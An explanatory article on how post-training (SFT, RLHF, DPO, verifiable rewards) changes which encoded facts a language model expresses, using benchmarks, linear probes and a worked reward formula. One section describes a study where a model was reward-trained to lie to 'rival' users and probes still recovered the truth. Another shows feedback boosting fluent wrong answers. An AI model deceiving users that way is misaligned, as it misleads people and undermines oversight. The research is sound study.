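# How human feedback changes which of its knowledge a language model expresses

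## What happens to a language model between pretraining and release?

A large language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Developers build one in two phases, pretraining and post-training. During pretraining, the model processes trillions of words from web pages, books and code and learns to predict each word from the ones before it. Post-training covers everything between pretraining and release, and it turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training has relied on human feedback. People called raters compare several of the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones the raters preferred.

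A language model learns most of what it can state about the world, from capital cities to the plots of novels, during pretraining. Many researchers think that later training leaves this knowledge intact and changes only which parts of it the model expresses. Judging that view requires some understanding of what each stage of training does to the model.

### Predicting the next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; it does no harm to think of them as words. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens reads "The quick brown fox" and puts out 32,000 probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the probability of "jumps". It then does the same for "over" after "jumps", and so on through the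 text. The quantity that training pushes down is

$$\text{Loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is all the text before it, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to that token. A model that spread its bets evenly over the vocabulary would give "jumps" a probability of 1/32,000, which adds 10.37 to the loss. A model that was certain of "jumps" would add nothing. Each training step changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, a little in the direction that lowers the sum.

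The formula has no term for truth or helpfulness, but the model still learns facts because they help it predict text. For example, a model that puts a high probability on "Berlin" after "The capital of Germany is" has a lower loss on text about Germany than one that does not. The model learns many facts this way because it trains on so much text. In *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more.

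Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant. As Patel points out, it may respond to a question with more questions, because its training text contains lists of questions. On a web page, "What is the capital of Germany?" could be the first line of a geography quiz, and "What is the capital of Austria?" would then be a good prediction of the next line. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists this habit along with three others: repeating the question, adding context to it, and answering it in a way people do not like, for instance incoherently.

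OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model from 2020, behaves the same way. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, told the news site Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 might respond to a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old by moving on to gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. He attributed this to the model guessing at the pattern of a random web page. This behavior doesn't mean that GPT-3 lacked information about the Moon landing, but it makes a base model hard to assess by talking to it. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives this difficulty as a reason for releasing two question-answering versions of a new model alongside the base version.

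### Example answers, then ratings

The first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model on these pairs. Patel stresses that the procedure is the same as in pretraining, including the loss function. There is much less text, and its quality is higher. Developers may also compute the loss only on the answers, so that the model learns to write answers and not questions.

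Developers add tokens to the vocabulary that never occur in ordinary text and use them to mark where the user's message and the reply begin. After enough examples, the model writes an answer after the reply token, whatever text comes before it. So an assistant that receives only the words "alligator and crocodile" replies with a comparison of the two animals, while a base model would more likely continue the phrase.

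SFT requires people to write the answers, which is slow and expensive. Picking the better of two existing answers is much easier, just as most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either. Lambert's lecture gives a sample pair of one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The rater picks the one that attributes it to Rayleigh scattering, in which the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones, over the one that mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff".

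In the standard scheme, the model writes both candidate answers, so the rater's choice only marks which of two things the model could already say is better. It does not teach the model what Rayleigh scattering is. This is the most intuitive reason to think that feedback selects among a model's knowledge rather than adding to it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such choices into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their version of RLHF became the template for assistants.

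"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts paired with answers, many of them written by a team of about 40 contractors. Raters then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the raters produced far more comparisons than there were prompts.

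Ouyang and colleagues then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number $r$. The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores.

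The reward model predicts which answer a rater would pick, not which answer is better, and it has no separate check on whether the answer is true. Its predictions are rough. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models correctly predicted the choices of raters whose data they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. These scores are better than they look, because the raters agreed with one another in only about 73% of cases.

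The last stage uses no new human feedback. The model writes answers to 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less. A penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the SFT model's keeps the model from producing strange text that happens to score well.

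### How the scheme has changed since 2022

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It uses the same pairs of preferred and rejected answers to adjust the model directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, as compared with the starting model. Lambert describes DPO as far simpler and cheaper, and estimates that it reaches 80% or more of the final performance. Practitioners still argue about whether full reinforcement learning is worth the extra trouble. Lambert thinks it generally gives better results but calls the evidence mixed.

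Some well-known assistants were never trained with reinforcement learning. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) reports that Meta put Llama 3.1 through several rounds of SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which the model writes many answers to a prompt and then trains on the best of them. Human preferences shaped Llama 3.1 as much as they shaped InstructGPT, though through different training methods.

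AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes the basic method: the developer writes down objectives, prompts a model to follow them, and pairs the resulting answers with unfiltered ones, marking the former as preferred. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the best-known case. Lambert remarks that much of what is still called human feedback is now AI feedback. People's judgements still enter through the written objectives and any human ratings that shaped the judging model.

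Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) departs further from the original idea by replacing human approval with an automatic check. The reward depends on whether a program finds the answer correct, for example by running a test on a piece of code or comparing the solution of a maths problem with the known result. Tam credits this method with producing the current generation of reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

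Developers now combine these methods. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Lambert says it was trained on roughly a million example answers and a million preference comparisons. He also says that developers have since used more computing power for every stage, with a growing share going to RLVR, and that the focus in 2026 has moved to training models as agents that act over many steps.

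A researcher who compares a recent assistant with its base model sees the combined effect of three or four kinds of training, and cannot attribute a difference to human feedback without examining the versions in between. Older models, and those with simple training recipes such as Llama 3.1, are easier to compare with their base models, though even they combine SFT with preference training.

### What a model has encoded and what it says

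Lambert's lecture illustrates the effect of the whole process with one everyday fact. Given the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with "George W. Bush, the governor of Florida in 2006 was Jeb Bush", then names John McCain as senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained from the same base model, replies that George W. Bush was the president in 2006 and gives the start and end dates of his two terms.

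Both models name the right man. The fact is encoded in both, meaning that it is stored in the weights in a way that at least one context can bring out. The models differ in expression, meaning what they say in a given situation. The base model treats the prompt as the start of a list of office-holders, while the post-trained model treats it as a question from someone who wants the answer.

A base model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" may still follow "What is the capital of Germany?" with another quiz question. Somebody who tried only the second prompt would conclude that the model did not know the answer. Recall is the model's ability to produce an encoded fact when asked for it in ordinary and varied ways, and this model's recall of the capital is patchy. Salience is how probable an answer is by default, compared with the model's other possible answers. After the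 second prompt, "Berlin" has low salience in the base model and would have high salience after SFT.

Salience affects the content of an answer as well as its format. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained model described a proposed reform that would give every US citizen health coverage. When prompted about the Heritage Foundation, the base model wrote in the organisation's voice, while the post-trained model called it a conservative think tank and listed its positions. The two models gave much the same advice on how to cook a steak. On the political prompts, post-training changed which things the model said about a subject as well as the layout. But each output is only one sample from many possible answers, so it can't show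 whether the partisan reply has vanished from the post-trained model or remains possible with a low probability.

The strong form of the claim is that feedback changes only a model's output, never its knowledge. The weak form is that feedback adds or removes comparatively little knowledge, and mostly changes the model's default responses and how easily its existing knowledge can be drawn out.

OpenAI stated something close to the weak form when it released InstructGPT. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says one way to see the process is that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. OpenAI reasoned that the additional training could teach the model little that was new because it used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. A year later *LIMA* went further, claiming in a passage Lambert quotes that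 models learn their knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely" in pretraining.

Raters preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is very unlikely to have contained more knowledge than one over a hundred times its size, so its advantage must have come mainly from how it used the knowledge it had. However, the comparison measured only what raters preferred, so it doesn't show whether the smaller model's store of facts also changed after pretraining.

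The argument from scale has held up less well. It concerned a model fine-tuned on 13,000 example prompts, and developers now use about a hundred times as many, followed by long runs of reinforcement learning. The argument also addresses only what training adds to a model, and a small amount of training may add little but still do damage.

Ouyang and colleagues found that, after RLHF, their model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the last stage of training reversed much of the decline. It is unclear from the scores alone whether the model had lost the abilities or had only become less likely to use them in the form the tests required.

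A more basic problem with the strong form is that nothing in the training method guarantees it. SFT alters the weights, which hold the model's knowledge, using the same loss function as pretraining. If an example answer contains a fact that the base model lacks, SFT raises the probability of that fact just as pretraining would have. Patel's description of SFT, that "in essence, nothing about the model changes" except a stronger tendency to follow questions with answers, is therefore helpful as an intuition but literally false. Whether SFT changes knowledge enough to matter is an empirical question. A single fact that a model demonstrably gained or lost through feedback would refute the strong form. The weak form is a claim about proportions, so testing it requires measuring what a model has encoded independently of its default answers.

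## How can one tell what a model knows apart from what it says?

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to produce it. An ordinary test score counts both as the same mistake. To separate them, researchers ask for the fact in several ways or examine the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.

### Continuing the text the model learned from

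A model can store a fact and still get it wrong when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the rock band Oasis's first gig, which was at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. Suppose a model names the wrong venue every time someone asks it "Where did Oasis play their first show?" A researcher then gives it the Wikipedia text about the gig, cut off just before the club's name, and the model fills in "the Boardwalk". The name appears nowhere in the extract, so unless the model guessed well, the fact is encoded in its weights even though the question alone does not bring it out.

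A model can also recall a fact in one direction but not the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. It may correctly say where Oasis played their first gig but be unable to answer "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" If the training text named the band before the venue, the model learned to recall the venue from the band, which does not guarantee that it can do the reverse.

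Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to measure how common such failures are. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. Two of the questions test encoding. One is the truncated passage, and the other is the same passage with a direct question in place of its last sentence, because assistants are better at answering questions than at continuing documents. Four more test recall from a short question, with two phrasings in each direction. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did most of the work of selecting facts and writing questions, with instructions to reject facts that are easy to guess. One example of what to avoid was "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", followed by a gap for "South Africa".

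Each model answered every question eight times, and a question's grade $g(q)$ is the share of its gradable answers that were correct. For a fact $f$, with $E_f$ the two passage questions and $Q_f$ the four short ones, the definitions are

$$\text{encoded: } \exists\, q \in E_f \text{ with } g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

A fact counts as encoded if the model usually gives it in answer to either passage question, and as known only if the model usually gives it in answer to all four short questions. A fact that is both encoded and known counts as recalled. The model answered the short questions in two rounds, one with "thinking" (writing out intermediate steps before answering) and one without. The encoding test never allowed thinking, because a model might work out a fact it had not stored.

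The study covered 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Five of them show the range, with figures in per cent of all facts:

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
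| Gemma3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 had stored nearly everything in the benchmark, but without thinking they failed to recall 26% and 34% of the facts respectively (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). The smallest model had not stored most of the facts. Within the Gemma3 family, as size increased from 1 billion to 27 billion weights, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but not recalled rose.

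When the strongest models miss rare facts, it is mainly because they fail to recall facts they have encoded. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without thinking first, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare ones.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds in at least one of two tries, but as known only if it succeeds in all four of four. A model that passed each question with a 90% chance, independently of the others, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%. In practice, a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the next, so the real effect is smaller. The definitions also can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 fails on about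 17% of its encoded facts even when tested on the two direct questions alone.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used a much more forgiving rule. They wrote five questions for each claim in a set of example answers and sampled two responses to each question from a base model, Qwen 3 4B. A claim counted as known if at least two questions produced a response that supported it and at most two produced a response that contradicted it. The model knew 79.4% of the claims by this rule. Gemma3 4B, a model of about the same size, knew 10.5% of the facts in WikiProfile without thinking. The two sets of facts surely differ in difficulty, so the figures are not comparable, but a percentage of "known" facts is hard to interpret without the rule used to count them.

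Passing the passage test is good evidence that a fact is in the weights, but failing it is weak evidence that the fact is missing, because another passage might have brought it out. The 95–98% figure also covers only facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in the training data, so it doesn't show how much a model has stored of a local newspaper or a specialist manual.

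### Why thinking helps with a one-step fact

Thinking helps models recall many facts that require no reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, including 64% for GPT-5 (21.5 of 33.7 percentage points). It recovered at most 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations, again using Oasis. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a model that was wrong in all eight attempts now answers "the Boardwalk" in two. It might let the model infer the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there where new bands played. Or the model might write down some of the band's early history, and this context might bring out the stored name, much as the Wikipedia passage does.

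More variety would raise the chance of at least one correct answer but would not make a model reliably correct. The models trained to think did become more reliable, which counts against variety as the explanation. Gemma3 had no such training and was only prompted to reason step by step. It became less reliable, so variety probably explains most of its gain. Inference is harder to rule out. A model that has not encoded one fact about a band may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it, so the higher recovery rate for encoded facts fits both inference and recall. Calderon and colleagues favour recall because it is the simpler explanation for facts that take only one step.

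### Recognising an answer

Multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognize a fact it fails to produce. In WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the questions ran in the direction of the original text and 74% when they ran in reverse. With four options, the difference disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better in reverse. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the association in both directions and that the reversal curse, as this difficulty with reversed questions is known, is a failure of recall.

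The result doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a list of options turns a reverse question into several direct ones. Given Oasis and three other bands, a model can check where each first played and pick the one that started at the Boardwalk, using only the link from band to venue. The multiple-choice result confirms that the fact is encoded, but a model that stored it only in that direction could produce the same result.

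A model can also find the right option by elimination. One WikiProfile question asks which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The options are Bobby Paterson, James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. Grant and Kerr had been in Friends Again, so a model that knew only that could rule them out and would have an even chance of picking Paterson. Several studies cited in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) have found that the order of the options also matters. WikiProfile shuffles the options so that each position holds the right answer twice in eight tries, so a model that always picks the first option gets 25%.

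### Reading the activations

A linear probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The researcher gives the model thousands of statements known to be true or false, records its activations at the last token of each, and trains a simple classifier on them to separate the true statements from the false ones. The probe is usually scored by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher value than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

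Probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.96 or more on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. Haller and colleagues then altered the statements without changing their topics, by adding typos, negating them, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging the words in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. The less the statements resembled ordinary text, the worse the probes did, even though the researchers trained new probes on the altered statements. The model's own true-or-false judgments, a test that did not use activations, deteriorated even faster.

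Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the stored knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar wording. In WikiProfile, none of 104 comparisons between a formal and a conversational wording showed a significant difference in success, which is evidence against this for ordinary rephrasing. Haller and colleagues altered their sentences far more drastically, and a garbled sentence tests whether the model can read it as well as whether it knows the fact. They also found that the probes got worse on exam questions that the model had answered correctly, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact.

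### Answers that never come out

Probes have also turned up facts that a model hardly ever states. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues asked three post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a certain book or who someone's spouse was. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and measured how well different scoring methods ranked the correct answers above the wrong ones:

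$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

The external scores used only the model's output probabilities, either how likely the model was to generate an answer or how likely it was to reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. If the probe ranks answers better than any external score does, the model has what Gekhman and colleagues call hidden knowledge.

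One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 attempts it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, the "True" score in five, and the probe in all eight. But the margins were thin, with the probe giving "Volvo" a score of 0.080 and the wrong answer "BMW Group" 0.065.

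Across all questions and models, the probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, largely because Llama was good at judging answers when asked. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer to the list, the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

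Repeated sampling can also miss a fact. An answer with a probability of 10% has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples. If the probability is one in 1,000, the chance of seeing the answer in 1,000 samples is 63%, and if it is one in 10,000, the chance falls to about 10%. But a correct answer that appears only once in 1,000 samples may be a lucky guess.

These facts may not be deeply hidden. Gekhman and colleagues worded each question only one way, to save computing power, and did not try a passage like those in WikiProfile. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge which seems accessible only through a model's internals may come out in the right context. If they are right, most of these facts could be found without examining the model's internals, but someone would have to come up with a passage that brings them out.

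### What a truth probe may be measuring instead

A probe can learn any property that separates its training examples, so if every true statement in them is also the statement the model is supposed to make, the probe could be detecting either property. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this problem with a small game. The prompt gives the value of an access flag, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

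With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on allies alone gets identical labels whichever of the two it is meant to detect. With rivals, they are always opposite. Swapping the labels swaps the two groups that the AUC compares, and therefore

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{truth}}$$

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 for truth in the rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the truth with a score of 1.000, so the first probe's low score did not show that the model had lost or concealed the true value.

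The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the separated labels may not account for all of the improvement. More seriously, the prompt stated the value, so the probe may just have found a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. The probe then performed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in deeper layers, which is hard to explain by copying. However, none of the models lied reliably in that version, and the result comes from one artificial game with one-character answers.

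Raters mostly approve of true answers, so a probe trained on ordinary questions can't distinguish "this is true" from "this is the answer an assistant should give". The two differ only on questions where raters favour a false answer, and a researcher has to include such questions to find out which one the probe detects.

Comparing two versions of a model also requires choosing whether to train a new probe for each version or keep the old one. Jayabahu tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 14 system prompts, without changing the weights. For one prompt, a new probe scored 0.080 on the rival conversations and a probe carried over from another prompt scored 0.986, although both were perfect on allies. A change in the score can therefore come from the probe alone.

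Even a probe that detects truth does not establish what the model believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures who held views now known to be false, such as Darwin, who believed that light travels through an ether. They used probes alongside a behavioural test, in which they presented a false claim as the model's own earlier answer and replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After SFT on in-character answers, Llama 3.3 70B played its roles convincingly but stood by such claims only 14% of the time. After more thorough character training that included DPO, it stood by them 62% of the time. Yet this training raised the probe's score for the claims by only 0.12, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the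 probes may track something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

### Changing the activations

A probe can find information that the model never uses. The standard way to test whether the model uses it is to intervene with activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" and "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher records the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second while overwriting its activations at one layer and one word with the recorded ones. If the model now outputs "Berlin", the copied activations carried something that determines the answer. Repeating this for every layer and word maps how the relevant information moves through the model.

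Patching shows which activations affect a model's answer in a particular pair of prompts, but the weights may store the fact somewhere else. For example, activations copied from the word "Germany" in an early layer may carry only the identity of the country, which later layers then use to look up the capital. Patching also works best when some prompt already makes the model produce the fact, so it is better at explaining recall than at discovering facts that no one has managed to get the model to state.

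A related method, steering, adds a fixed pattern to the activations. Jayabahu steered the lying Gemma model along the direction that the perfect probe had found, but at most two of 1,000 answers became truthful. In a Qwen model, stronger steering made 57% of the answers truthful when the flag was set to 1, though this may only have biased the model towards answering "1". The true value was plainly readable from both models' activations, but there is no good evidence that either model used this direction to choose its answer.

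### Which stage of training caused the difference?

Each of these methods describes a model at one point in its training. WikiProfile doesn't compare base models with their post-trained versions, and *Inside-Out* used only post-trained models. Neither study shows whether GPT-5 or Gemma lost access to some facts in post-training, gained access to others, or had the same trouble beforehand. Outsiders can't find this out for GPT-5 because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

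Even when a developer publishes the base model, it is hard to tell which stage of later training changed what the model says. Becker and colleagues asked models for short biographies of 500 people. Alibaba's released Qwen 3 4B assistant declined 243 times, and Wikipedia supported 60.5% of the claims it did make. Becker and colleagues also trained two versions of the base model themselves, using only SFT. The version trained on ordinary example answers declined four times, and 36.0% of its claims were supported. The other version was trained on the same examples, rewritten to leave out claims that the base model could not recall. It declined 252 times, and 56.2% of its claims were supported. SFT alone can therefore produce roughly the behaviour of the released assistant, so that model's caution need not come from human preferences or reinforcement learning, though these results don't show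 how Alibaba's model acquired it.

Comparing checkpoints, or saved versions of a model, from just before and just after preference training avoids this problem. The Allen Institute for AI published a checkpoint for each stage of Tülu 3's post-training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked how habits these models had learned from their SFT data changed in the later stages. Some habits grew stronger and some weaker, but they generally did not disappear. The researchers found no simple rule that predicted which way a habit would change. A trait of the final model may therefore come from SFT even if DPO made it stronger or weaker.

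Published checkpoints come from a single order of training stages, with a single set of data for each stage. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both, though it studied political preferences rather than facts. The researchers made 297 versions of Llama 3.1 8B by combining SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in different orders and with data that leaned to varying degrees towards either US party. Models whose last stage used very different mixtures of data sometimes ended up with the same political preference. The effect of a round of preference training depends on the training that came before it, so even a clean comparison of two neighbouring checkpoints measures that effect in only one recipe.

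## How does rewarding preferred answers change which answers come out?

Raters choose between two answers but don't specify how often the model should give each one, so training has to turn many such choices into new probabilities. Under ideal conditions, a short formula gives these probabilities exactly. In the formula, the model's possible answers stay the same and only their probabilities change. This makes it the best mathematical argument for the view that feedback changes what a model expresses but not what it knows. How well the argument applies to real models depends on how closely their training follows the formula.

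### From choices to rewards

InstructGPT's reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,y)$. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, to predict which of two answers a person will choose. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 therefore predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, so comparisons can't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

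The size of the difference depends on how often raters agree. If 60% of them choose A over B, the difference is 0.41, whether they think A is slightly or far better.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

The reinforcement learning stage looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

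The first term is the average reward of the answers that the new model writes. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of SFT, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

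It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. The developer chooses the number $\beta$, which sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting model.

The best possible model under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

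Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, give a proof that comes down to two steps. Solving the formula for $r$ and putting the result into the objective turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first part does not depend on the new model. The second part is never positive and is zero only if the new model equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ scores higher than any other model.

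DPO aims at the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula to express the reward through the model's own probabilities and substituted that into the Bradley–Terry model. $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers belong to the same prompt, and the loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

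In theory, then, it makes no difference to the final probabilities whether a developer uses RLHF or DPO.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the starting model has only four possible answers. It says "Canberra" 10% of the time and "possibly Canberra, but please check" 5% of the time. It writes a fluent paragraph naming Sydney 25% of the time. In the remaining 60% of cases it replies with another quiz question. The rater may or may not know that Sydney is wrong. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives the following results, with probabilities in per cent:

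| Answer | Before | Reward if the rater misses the error | After | Reward if the rater spots the error | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and blunt | 10 | 2 | 25.1 | 2 | 62.2 |
| Correct and hedged | 5 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 11.4 |
| Wrong but fluent | 25 | 2 | 62.8 | −1 | 7.7 |
| Irrelevant | 60 | −1 | 7.5 | −1 | 18.6 |

For the first result, 0.10 times $e^2$ (about 7.39) is 0.739. The products for all four answers add up to 2.943, and 0.739 divided by 2.943 is 25.1%.

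The rater who misses the error makes the model much more likely to answer the question, and it now names the right city 30% of the time instead of 15%. But it also names Sydney 63% of the time instead of 25%. "Sydney" was two and a half times as probable as the blunt "Canberra" before training, and it still is. The general rule for two answers $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid x)} \cdot e^{\,(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

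so equal rewards leave the old ratio as it was. A rater who can't tell a true answer from a false one passes the starting model's own preference straight through. The correct answer was available in both cases, and only the rater's knowledge decided whether it became the default.

The hedged answer becomes less likely with the first rater even though its reward is positive. An answer gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 1.08 for this rater. Raters who mildly prefer confident answers can therefore make a model less likely to express doubt, even if they never give hedged answers a negative reward.

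The penalty keeps the model from settling on a single answer. Always naming Sydney would earn the full reward of 2 but carry a penalty of 1.39, for a net score of 0.61. The mixture in the table earns an average reward of 1.73 with a penalty of 0.65, for a net score of 1.08. If $\beta$ is 10, the penalty for changing the model is so large that the quiz question still comes out 53% of the time. If $\beta$ is 0.5, Sydney and the blunt "Canberra" together come out 98% of the time.

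The ideal procedure multiplies each answer's probability by some factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models rarely give a piece of text a probability of exactly zero, though. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every option some probability, the optimum does too, so in that case the ideal procedure doesn't completely remove any answer.

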